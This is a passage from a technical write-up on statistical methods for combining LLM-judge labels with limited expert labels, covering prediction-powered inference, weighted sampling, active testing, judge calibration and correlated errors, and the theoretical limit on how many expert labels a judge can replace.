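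The package also corrected a false finding in real data, a set of 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo had six language models score the same essays and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average agreed with the human scores well enough to pass the usual check. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.66. But in a test that used only the models' scores, the difference between topics was highly significant (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays about being busy.

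With PPI, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of the human-scored essays, and the corrected test wrongly found a difference in 5% of them, as expected from a test at the 5% level. Adding the model scores also made the estimates from 30 human scores per topic about as precise as estimates from 47 human scores alone.

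## Whether labels chosen for training can also measure quality

In the invented pool, labelling 500 doubtful items corrects the most errors but gives an estimated error rate of 30%, when the true rate is 4.8%. A random sample gives the right rate but corrects few errors. A team can often get much of both benefits by choosing items at random but giving doubtful ones a higher chance of being chosen.

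### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

The team gives every item a known inclusion probability, π, that is above zero. It then counts each labelled item 1/π times, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × sum of (error / π) over the labelled items

Here N is the size of the pool, and "error" is 1 if the expert rejects the model's label and 0 otherwise. An item with a 0.1 probability of being selected counts as ten items when it is selected, so on average it counts once. This holds for every item, so the estimate is right on average however strongly the selection favours doubtful items.

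Suppose experts label 133 doubtful items and 367 confident ones, drawn at random within each group:

| | Doubtful | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the pool | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Expert labels | 133 | 367 |
| Inclusion probability | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Items that each label represents | 7.5 | 24.5 |
| Errors the experts should find | 40 | 7 |
| Estimated errors in the group | 300 | 180 |

The unweighted estimate of the error rate is 9.4%, from 47 errors in 500 labels, but the weighted estimate is 4.8%, or 480 errors in 10,000 items.

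The team has to set each item's probability of selection before labelling starts. A rule that always picks the 500 items with the highest selection scores gives every other item a probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of selection. Uncertainty sampling usually works this way, so a team can't use the resulting labels as an audit afterwards.

Very small selection probabilities also make a single audit unreliable. Suppose the team gives each confident item a 0.1% chance of being labelled, which yields about nine labels, and spends the other 491 on doubtful items. Each error the experts find among the confident items counts as 1,000 errors, or 10 percentage points. In about 84% of such audits they would find none, and the estimate would be about 3%. In most of the others they would find one, and the estimate would be about 13%. The average over many audits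 is still 4.8%, but hardly any single audit would give an estimate close to that.

### The best split for measuring

For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size times the spread within it. This rule, called Neyman allocation, is the same one used in stratified PPI. For an error rate p, the spread (standard deviation) is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.46 in the doubtful group and 0.14 in the confident one. Multiplying by group size gives 458 and 1,260, so 27% of the labels, or 133, should go to doubtful items. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 774 labels on randomly chosen items.

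Correcting labels calls for a different split, with all 500 labels going to doubtful items. The two aims conflict less than this suggests, however, because a team can move a long way from the best split for measuring before it loses much precision:

| Doubtful labels | Confident labels | Errors corrected | 95% margin | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50, by chance | About 450, by chance | 24 | ±1.9 points | 500 |
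| 133 | 367 | 47 | ±1.5 points | 774 |
| 300 | 200 | 94 | ±1.8 points | 529 |
| 400 | 100 | 122 | ±2.5 points | 279 |
| 500 | 0 | 150 | No estimate for the pool | – |

If the team labels 300 doubtful items and 200 confident ones, it corrects almost four times as many errors as with a simple random sample and measures the error rate slightly better. It corrects 56 fewer errors than it would by labelling only doubtful items. The improvement in measurement is a rough figure, since the estimate for the confident group would rest on about four errors. For most teams, this split still looks like a better use of 500 labels than a simple random sample or doubtful items alone.

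### Measuring with a model that is still learning

The same weighting works with PPI. Zrnic and Candès combined the two in 2024 in a method called active statistical inference. It averages corrected labels like those in design-based supervised learning, and sets π according to the model's uncertainty. Sfyraki and Wang (2026) restate in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* that this estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on the item. For yes-or-no labels, the expected squared error is the chance that the model is wrong.

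In the invented pool, a doubtful item should be about 3.9 times as likely as a confident one to go to an expert, which gives about 150 doubtful and 350 confident labels. This narrows the margin of error on the share of acceptable answers from ±2.1 percentage points to ±1.8. Giving every item the same chance would take about 724 expert labels to reach that precision, so choosing by uncertainty needs about 31% fewer.

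One version of the method lets the same labels train the model and measure the pool's quality. Items arrive one at a time. The model labels each item, and the team decides at random whether to ask an expert as well. The team uses any expert label first to correct the estimate and then to train the model. Every correction therefore compares an expert's label with a prediction from a model not yet trained on that label, as prediction-powered inference (PPI) requires.

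This measures the average expert label in the pool, not the accuracy of the finished model. Each label tested the version of the model that existed when the label was collected, and later versions may be better. To measure the final version's quality, a team still needs labels it hasn't used for training.

### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody knows in advance how wrong the model will be on an item, so a team has to estimate it. It can train a second model to predict the first one's errors, or use the first model's own uncertainty. Gligorić and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to state its confidence in each label and use the answers to decide which items people should label. Overconfidence doesn't bias the final estimate, because the weights depend on the probabilities the team actually used to select items. It does make the estimate less precise, and LLM judges are often overconfident.

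The greatest danger is an item that the model gets wrong with complete confidence, because its inclusion probability would be close to zero and its weight very large. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the uncertainty-based probability with a constant one, using equal parts in their experiments. With 500 labels for 10,000 items, the constant probability is 5%, so no item's probability can fall below 2.5% and no weight can exceed 40.

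Sfyraki and Wang varied that mixture. They reran the original code to estimate two politicians' approval ratings from a post-election survey, and a constant probability gave slightly narrower intervals than the half-and-half mixture. They saw much the same pattern with ratings of text politeness and wine, and with synthetic data.

They then tested a rule that uses past errors, but not the current item, to set the probability of requesting a label. In theory, the best such rule uses the highest constant rate the budget allows, and theirs quickly settled at that rate. Over 50 trials on each of the four datasets, its intervals were about as wide as the mixture's, and marginally narrower on two. Both methods beat a baseline that also used a constant rate but never retrained its model. Most of the gain apparently came from training the model on the new labels, and little came from choosing which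 items to label.

The theory doesn't cover rules that look at the current item, so it can't show that good uncertainty scores are worthless. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, derive a formula that suggests when they help. Let σ be how unpredictable the human label for an item remains once the model labels are known (its standard deviation). If the team chooses items in proportion to σ, and no probability reaches its upper or lower limit, the variance falls by

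(variance of σ across items) / (share of items that people label)

If every item is equally unpredictable, σ doesn't vary and the gain is zero. In the invented pool, selection removes about 24% of the variance that depends on where the labels go. But if the model were wrong on 15% of the confident items instead of 2%, selection would remove less than 1%, even though the model would still be wrong twice as often on doubtful items. Tastes in wine and politeness may be similarly hard to predict on nearly every item, which would explain why a constant rate did so well. Sfyraki and Wang raise another possibility, that the uncertainty estimates were poor.

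### Testing a finished model on chosen examples

A team can also choose which examples to label for testing a trained model, which is called active testing. It works best when people label the examples on which the model is likely to do badly. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the loss on each example. The team samples examples with probability proportional to that predicted loss, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

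*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed for active testing enough to make it practical for language models. Earlier methods retrained the surrogate model after each new label. The new method uses an ordinary language model as the surrogate, with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and keeps it unchanged throughout the test.

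They tested 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on four text classification tasks, including sentiment and hate speech, with up to 400 labels. The median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random testing. The smaller model worked well as a surrogate for the larger one. The method also worked when they chose examples using only the surrogate's uncertainty, so the large model had to answer only the examples that people labelled.

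An alternative to weighting is to use the surrogate's predictions in place of the missing labels. With a fixed surrogate, this did significantly worse than weighting in most tests. A poor surrogate makes a weighted estimate less precise, but its errors directly enter an estimate that relies on its predictions.

A team that runs a test once also needs to know how much to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses (the bootstrap). Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most settings with at least 100 labels. The bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee here because each choice of example depends on earlier ones.

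### How a few wrong labels spoiled a test

Active testing failed badly in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model served as the surrogate in its own test on movie-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset.

Removing the 45 sentences whose recorded label had a probability below about 0.7% under the model reduced the problem. Raising the limit to about 5%, which removed 136 of the 10,000 sentences, eliminated it. A manual check found that 67% of the 136 had the wrong label.

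Small selection probabilities probably magnified the labelling errors. The surrogate and the tested model agreed on these sentences, so the method expected almost no loss on them and gave them a low probability of selection. When it did select one, the wrong label produced a huge apparent loss, which was then multiplied by the large weight given to unlikely selections. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate, which presumably agreed less closely with the tested model, did not cause this failure.

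Experts make mistakes too, and unequal selection probabilities can magnify the effect of a mistake on the estimated error rate. In a random audit of 500 items from the pool, one wrong expert label shifts the estimate by 0.2 points. If the item instead had a 0.1% chance of selection, its label gets a larger weight, and the same mistake shifts the estimate by 10 points. A team that uses unequal probabilities should therefore have a second expert check any label with a large weight.

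### Keeping the weights small

The weighting that Berrada and colleagues used doesn't work well on answers longer than a word or two. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests it on models that write out their reasoning, where it failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. A better measure of uncertainty didn't help. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights on individual examples, which become very large when the surrogate has low uncertainty about a question that is difficult for the tested model.

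Their alternative returns to groups:

1. A smaller model answers each question ten times.
2. The researchers group the answers by meaning and calculate their entropy, so that two wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement.
3. They divide the questions into five groups by entropy, and put those with ten matching answers in a group of their own.
4. They give each group labels in proportion to its size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where p is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one.
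5. They draw questions at random within each group.

The 0.75 keeps the method close to random sampling. Since √(p(1 − p)) can't exceed 0.5, a question in the most uncertain group is at most about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as one in the least uncertain group, apart from rounding. This limit prevents any single label from dominating the result.

The savings were modest but consistent. These are the numbers of labels needed for equal precision:

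| Benchmark | Random sampling | Chosen labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 80 | 68 | 15% |

In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, the method reduced the mean squared error by 16% on average compared with random sampling, close to the 17% possible with perfect knowledge of the spread in each group. Better allocation could therefore have added little. Larger reductions would need groups that separate right from wrong answers more sharply, as the invented pool does. Liu and colleagues tested only questions whose answers a program can check, so their results may not hold for advice or other open-ended writing.

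### Stopping an audit early

A team that pays for each label will want to check the results as they arrive and stop once they are clear enough. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals don't account for these repeated checks. If the team checks after every 100 labels up to 500, the chance that at least one of the five intervals misses the true value is about 14%, not 5%.

Gao, Hu and colleagues construct intervals that stay valid however often the team checks the results. The method works like assigning a gambler to each possible value of the average human label. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value as labels arrive. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The team rules out every value whose gambler has reached $20, and the remaining values form the interval. Because the 5% limit covers the whole sequence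 of bets, the team can stop at any point.

Their method also learns which items to send for human labelling. It samples at a constant rate until it has at least 30 human labels, then uses those labels to estimate how unpredictable each new item is. They recommend estimating unpredictability from human labels instead of relying on how much the model judges disagree. Every item keeps a minimum chance of being selected.

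On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest competing method. However, being able to stop at any time requires more labels. A team that fixed its sample size in advance would need at most about 385 random human labels, and no model labels, for an ordinary 95% interval of the same width. For an audit of 500 items, fixing the sample size in advance is probably better.

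### When earlier votes decide the next comparison

Platforms that rank language models often use the votes so far to choose which two models to compare next. They may favour close rivals or new models, for example, which makes some pairs more likely to be compared than others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring these unequal probabilities can produce a wrong ranking even with unlimited data.

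This can happen when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If every pair counts equally, all three models get the same score. If the platform shows A against B most often, the fitted scores rank A first, C second and B last. If it shows B against C most often, B comes first and C last. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the platform shows most, and more votes would only make it look more certain.

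Sargent and colleagues divide each vote's contribution by the probability of showing that pair, then add predictions from an LLM judge and correct them as PPI does. A separate weight for each pair can remove the judge's influence where its predictions are poor. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as a weighted estimate from human votes alone. In synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% for the same precision.

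A better judge reduces the random sampling needed, but the platform can never stop sampling at random unless the judge is perfect. The intervals are also valid only at a time chosen in advance, so a platform that publishes its ranking as soon as one model pulls ahead would need a method like that of Gao, Hu and colleagues.

### Splitting labels between training and correction

Retraining after every few labels isn't always practical. A team that receives all its labels in one batch can use some to train the model and keep the rest to correct it. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, work out how many to use for each. If s of n labels go to training and there are plenty of unlabelled items, the variance of the PPI estimate is about

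(variance of the trained model's errors) / (n − s)

Training on more labels makes the numerator smaller, but it also makes the denominator smaller because fewer labels are left for correction. So using 10% of the labels for training improves the estimate only if it reduces the variance of the model's errors by more than 10%. The estimate beats the plain average of all n human labels only if the trained model explains more than s/n of the variation in those labels.

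PPI removes a constant error of any size, so Ye and colleagues train the model to make consistent errors rather than small ones. This reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42% compared with ordinary training, which minimises the mean squared error.

The experiments used professional critics' wine reviews and a small network that predicts each rating from a numerical representation of the text. The variance of the network's errors closely followed the curve 11.06 × s^(−0.318) + 2.17, where s is the number of training labels and 2.17 is the variance that no amount of training removes. For 10,000 labels, the curve implies that about 10% should go to training, and the experimental results matched. If the curve also holds for very small samples, a team with 500 labels should use about 76 of them, or 15%, for training. The full method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average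 of human ratings, though part of that saving comes from PPI itself.

Ye and colleagues treat training only as a way to improve the estimate. A team that also wants to use the trained model has a reason to use a larger share of its labels for training, and it can do so with little loss of precision. In the wine experiment, precision hardly changed as the share used for training varied from 5% to 20%. According to the fitted curve, using half of the labels for training would have made the interval roughly 20% wider.

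## Whether uncertainty finds the examples that experts can correct

Sending experts the items a model is uncertain about helps only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong and the experts can settle those items. The model may be confidently wrong, in which case no expert sees the item, or it may be uncertain about an item on which the experts also disagree.

### How a model can be wrong and sure

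A model's confidence reflects how consistently its training pointed to one answer, not whether that answer is true. If most of its training documents give an outdated dose for a drug, the model will probably repeat that dose with high confidence, however many times the team asks.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of its 90%-confident labels are right. The usual measure of calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of labels with similar confidence. A judge that is 95% confident in every label but right on only 70% of them has an error of 25 percentage points.

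Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one that was subtly wrong. When the judges stated their own confidence, the errors ranged from 12 to 74 points. The results included these:

| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 points |
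| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 points |

Asking GPT-4o ten times and counting the votes gave an even larger error of 47 points. These judges are more than a year old and the pairs were deliberately hard, so current judges are probably better calibrated on ordinary data.

Routing can still work with an overconfident judge if the judge is less confident in its wrong labels than in its right ones. If it were 99% confident in its right labels and 95% confident in its wrong ones, experts could find every error by starting with the less confident labels. Researchers measure this ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a random right label has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An uninformative confidence score has an AUROC of 0.5, and the invented pool's two groups give about 0.78.

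Some judges tend to be more confident when they are wrong. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), the probabilities that three Qwen3.5 judges assigned to their verdicts had AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. A team that sent the judges' least confident verdicts to experts would probably have found fewer errors than if it had sent a random sample.

Training on model labels can make the problem worse. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, classifiers trained on language models' labels were more confident in their mistakes than classifiers trained on human labels. Depending on the classifier and the labelling model, 11% to 39% of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels had a confidence above 0.90.

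### Why several models make the same mistake

The team could instead compare answers from several models and send experts the items on which the models disagree. But this only finds mistakes that the models don't share, and language models may share many because they learn from much of the same text by similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

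Recent judges show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of them, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two judges with the same error rate p and an error correlation of ρ,

chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong = p + ρ(1 − p)

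If each judge has an error rate p of 8% and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.56, the second judge also errs on about 60% of the examples the first gets wrong. Disagreement between them would reveal only about 40% of the first judge's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On the decision models' most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time for one decision model and 86.5% for the other. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been about half. Some of these errors may not be real mistakes, since the human raters could have followed conventions that the written rubric left out.

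Disagreement can also flag too much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people:

| Verdicts | Items | Majority verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine agree | 319 | about 29 (9%) |
| At least one differs | 681 | about 251 (37%) |

Experts who reviewed every disputed item would see about 90% of the errors, but they would have to label two thirds of the dataset. Many of those items also had no clear answer. On 821 of the 1,000 items, fewer than 80% of the people agreed.

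*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that collecting more labels of the same kind from a model judge can't separate quality from a bias that affects every comparison in the same way. Suppose a judge adds one point for elaborate wording. An elaborate answer of quality 3 then wins as often as a plain answer of quality 4, so the judge's choices don't reveal how much of a win is due to quality and how much to wording. In their tests, ten trusted labels were enough to check whether a correction for the bias helped. Showing the judge the same content in plain and elaborate versions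 also separated the bias from quality.

### When a model trains on its own mistakes

Confident errors can do even more damage when a model learns from its own labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model answered each problem eight times, the most common answer became the label, and training made answers that matched it more likely. Performance improved at first and then collapsed. Training made wrong majority answers more common, and so more likely to win the next vote. Training was stable when the researchers left out the problems with wrong majority answers.

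They then looked for the problems on which a correct label would help most. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and training pushes its probability up or down by

push = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all eight rewards are the same, every push is zero. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a correct label by how far it changes the eight pushes (the square root of the summed squared differences). The formula gives these values:

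| The model's eight answers | Value of a correct label |
|---|---|
| Majority answer is right | 0 |
| 5 give one wrong answer, 3 give other wrong answers | 2.8 |
| 5 give one wrong answer, 3 are right | 5.7 |
| 7 give one wrong answer, 1 is right | 5.7 |
| All 8 give the same wrong answer | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling would rank the 5–3 split well above the 7–1 split, although a correct label is worth the same in both. The last row shows that this kind of training can't fix errors the model makes every time, because a correct label has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces the right answer.

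Calculating this value requires the correct label, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it. CARE trains two small classifiers on the labels collected so far, using the model's internal state, the lengths of its answers and how the votes split. The first selects problems whose majority answer looks reliable, and these keep the model's label. The second predicts which of the remaining problems would benefit most from a correct label. CARE leaves the rest out of training.

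Wang and colleagues compared it with several other ways of choosing 20% of the problems for correct labels. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, for Qwen3 models of three sizes:

| Problems with correct labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, highest entropy of answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, least probable answers | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
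| 20%, highest true value | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing by entropy worked about as well as choosing at random, and neither was much better than having no correct labels. CARE's large lead comes only partly from choosing better problems. It also dropped most of the doubtful majority answers, while the other methods trained on all the remaining ones, including those that were wrong. This is probably why CARE beat even the method that was given the true values.

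Removing the self-labelled problems from the other methods improved their performance, though CARE still beat most of them. Replacing CARE's second classifier with random selection lowered CARE's performance, so the classifier does contribute something. All the correct labels came from an answer key, and the tasks were mathematics and logic puzzles, so the method has not yet been tested on questions where experts might be wrong or disagree.

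### What random checks of confident items cost

The simplest protection against confident errors is to reserve some expert labels for a random sample of the items the model is confident about. In the invented pool, this corrects fewer errors than labelling only uncertain items, because errors are much rarer in the confident group.

The benefit is that one error can reveal a pattern. Suppose that 60 of the 180 confident errors involve the same drug, about which the model is always wrong:

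| Labels on confident items | Errors corrected directly | Chance of finding an error with that drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0% |
| 50 | 136 | 28% |
| 100 | 122 | 49% |
| 200 | 94 | 74% |

With 100 checks, the team gives up 28 direct corrections for about an even chance of discovering the problem. If it could then search for the drug's name and correct the other 59 labels without more expert help, it would gain about 29 corrections on average, roughly as many as it gave up. If the confident errors had nothing in common, it would lose the 28. A team that cares about drug doses may accept that risk, because otherwise it would never learn about the pattern.

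A check like this also tests the selection rule. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used language models to decide which entries in two logic datasets to relabel first. It recommends a small calibration set for each new model or dataset, to confirm that the models rarely flag correct entries as wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a way to choose items for human audit that controls the error rate even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Both methods require people to label some items they would otherwise have skipped.

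### Examples the model can't learn from

Choosing items by uncertainty can also give experts items where their labels don't help. Karamcheti and colleagues found this in *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), which tested models that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, active learning failed to beat random selection. The selection rules kept choosing groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as questions that required reading text in the picture or knowing facts it did not show. After the researchers removed many of these "collective outliers" from the pool, active learning needed fewer labels.

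Most people could have answered these questions, so the labels weren't necessarily ambiguous. The models stayed uncertain however many of the questions they were trained on, because they lacked the abilities needed to learn from them. Today's models can read text in pictures, so the same questions would no longer be outliers. A team can check for this problem by training the model on a batch and testing whether it improves on unseen items of the same kind. If it doesn't, the team should use its remaining labels on other kinds of items.

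### When several answers are acceptable

Sometimes qualified people could reasonably give more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced-choice ratings, where the rater must pick one answer, with response-set ratings, where the rater can mark every answer that seems reasonable.

Take a comment that 30% of raters consider toxic and 30% consider not toxic, while the other 40% think either answer is reasonable. If f is the share of that last group who pick "toxic" when they have to choose, then

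share of raters who choose "toxic" = 30% + 40% × f

The result can be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The majority label therefore depends on how raters choose when they have no strong opinion, and habit or a detail of the instructions may influence that choice. With response sets, 70% of raters mark "toxic" as reasonable and 70% mark "not toxic" as reasonable, which shows the ambiguity.

This affects which judge a team chooses. Suppose there are 100 comments, of which 60 have one right answer and 40 could go either way, and the human raters chose "not toxic" for all 40:

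| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 60 clear comments | 50 | 60 |
| Verdict on the 40 ambiguous comments | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Agreement with forced choices | 90% | 60% |
| Gives an acceptable answer | 90% | 100% |

Judge A looks much better because it shares the raters' habit, but only judge B makes no real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by allowing for several acceptable answers. That figure comes from one task, and their model assumes that all raters are equally likely to make mistakes.

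If a team uses its 500 expert labels on ambiguous items, the experts will often contradict the model, but these disagreements aren't errors when both answers are acceptable. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) would still count them as errors, because it treats the experts' forced choices as the truth. The team could let experts mark several answers, or add a "depends" option with clear instructions for using it. It could then leave items marked this way out of the error count and use them to teach the model that these questions are open.

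### A second opinion or a new item

After an expert labels an item, the team can pay for a second opinion on it or a first label on another item. If the aim is to correct errors, the choice depends mostly on how often experts are wrong.

Assume two possible labels, independent mistakes, and plenty of doubtful items on which the model is wrong 30% of the time. An expert who is wrong 10% of the time removes 20 errors per 100 new items. For second opinions, the team asks another expert about each labelled item and brings in a third if the first two disagree. This takes 1.18 more labels per item on average and cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, or about 6 fewer errors per 100 labels:

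| Expert error rate | Errors removed by 100 first labels | Errors removed by 100 further opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 4 |
| 10% | 20 | 6 |
| 20% | 10 | 7 |
| 30% | 0 | 6 |

The two options are equally good when experts are wrong about 23% of the time. If every disagreement came from a mistake, the 71% agreement among OpenAI's experts would imply an error rate of about 18%, so new items would be better. The 60% agreement on summaries in Banerjee and colleagues' check would imply about 28%, so second opinions would be better.

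Second opinions are much more valuable when an expert contradicts a confident model. Suppose experts who are wrong 10% of the time check 1,000 confident labels:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 980 | 20 |
| Expert contradicts the model | 98 | 18 |

Only 18 of the 116 contradictions, or 16%, are real model errors. Accepting every contradiction would raise the number of wrong labels from 20 to 100. Among doubtful items, about 79% of contradictions would be real errors, so one expert label is usually enough. Wrong human labels on confident items also spoiled one of Berrada and colleagues' active tests. The second expert should work without seeing the model's label, because people tend to adopt it, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found with 410 annotators.

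Disagreement between a person and a model can also show what the person missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked attributes of speakers, such as "vegetarian", in more than 10,000 short texts. An expert then reviewed the items where people and models disagreed. The original annotators had rarely applied a wrong label to those items, but for most attributes they had missed a large share of the cases, often about half.

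These calculations assume that disagreement comes from mistakes. If the item is ambiguous, a third opinion breaks the tie but doesn't make the label more correct. Before paying for a third opinion, the team could ask the two experts for their reasons. If one missed a fact, they will probably agree once they discuss it. If they weigh the same facts differently, the team should record both answers.

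### How far better scores and guidelines help

Supporters of active learning answer these problems by selecting items on which a committee of models disagrees. In theory, this disagreement measures only epistemic uncertainty, so the method skips ambiguous items. But disagreement within Gleave and Irving's committees predicted errors poorly, probably because their members were too similar.

A more varied committee can send experts many labels that are already correct. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open models, which were right about 66% of the time. If the errors were fully independent, a small model would disagree with a 92%-accurate judge on about 37% of items and catch two thirds of the judge's errors. But the judge would be wrong on only about 14% of those items, compared with 8% of the whole dataset, so experts would spend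 most of their time confirming correct labels.

Learned error predictors have done better in tests. Qi and colleagues trained one on features of the judge's written reasoning, such as whether its individual checks support its final verdict. This raised the AUROC for the Qwen3.5 judges to between 0.56 and 0.70, and reached 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini. Other predictors use the judge's internal activations, as in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), or a second model's estimate of the chance that each label is wrong, as in *ACT as Human* (2025). A predictor trained on human labels needs examples of confident errors to learn to detect them, so the random checks of confident items also provide training data. If the predictor is a language model, it may also make the same mistakes as the judge.

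Clearer guidelines could make some disputed items answerable. If experts disagree about whether a reply is alarmist because no guideline specifies how many rare side effects it may list, one written rule could settle every similar case and help a team reach the 0.8 kappa that Krause and Chang recommend. The expert in *WhoSaidIt* worked from refined guidelines but also had fewer items and looked only at disagreements, so we can't credit the better labels to the guidelines alone.

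To test this directly, researchers would randomly give experts either the old guidelines or ones rewritten using the disputed cases, then compare each group's agreement on new items. Even an arbitrary rule can make experts agree, so the researchers would also need to check that independent experts prefer the answers of a model trained on the new labels.

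## How large the savings are once all costs are counted

Halving the number of expert labels rarely halves the total cost, because running model judges, choosing items to label and waiting for experts also cost money. When the labels are for measurement, there is also a mathematical limit on how many of them a model judge can replace.

### Why a judge can at most halve the labels

A team can use an older model's verdicts to reduce the number of expert labels it needs to measure how often a new model is right. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the older model is no better at the task than the new one, even unlimited verdicts can cut that number by no more than half.

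The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The experts and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts.
- The experts label a random sample of the answers.
- The team's estimate is right on average, whatever the judge's biases.
- The judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the new model is right.

The last assumption defines "no better at the task". If the new model is right 90% of the time, the judge agrees with the experts on at most 90% of the model's answers.

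Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to prove that no method can multiply the value of the labels by more than 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the judge's. They then check every way the judge's mistakes could be distributed and find that ρ² never exceeds one half.

An example shows where the half comes from. The new model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them. The most useful judge that makes 100 mistakes rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. The 800 answers it accepts are all right, so their labels have no variance. Each of the 200 answers it rejects has a 50% chance of being right, so its label has a variance of 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no label. The average variance is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05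 with the judge and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without it, so each expert label with the judge is worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels without it.

In this best case, the multiplier is twice the share of answers the new model gets right, so it approaches two only as accuracy approaches 100%. It is 1.2 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 1.98 for one that is right 99% of the time.

Other judges that make 100 mistakes are less useful:

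| Wrong answers caught (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) | Value of 500 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 900 |
| 90 | 90 | 820 |
| 50 | 50 | 623 |
| 0 | 0 | 500 |

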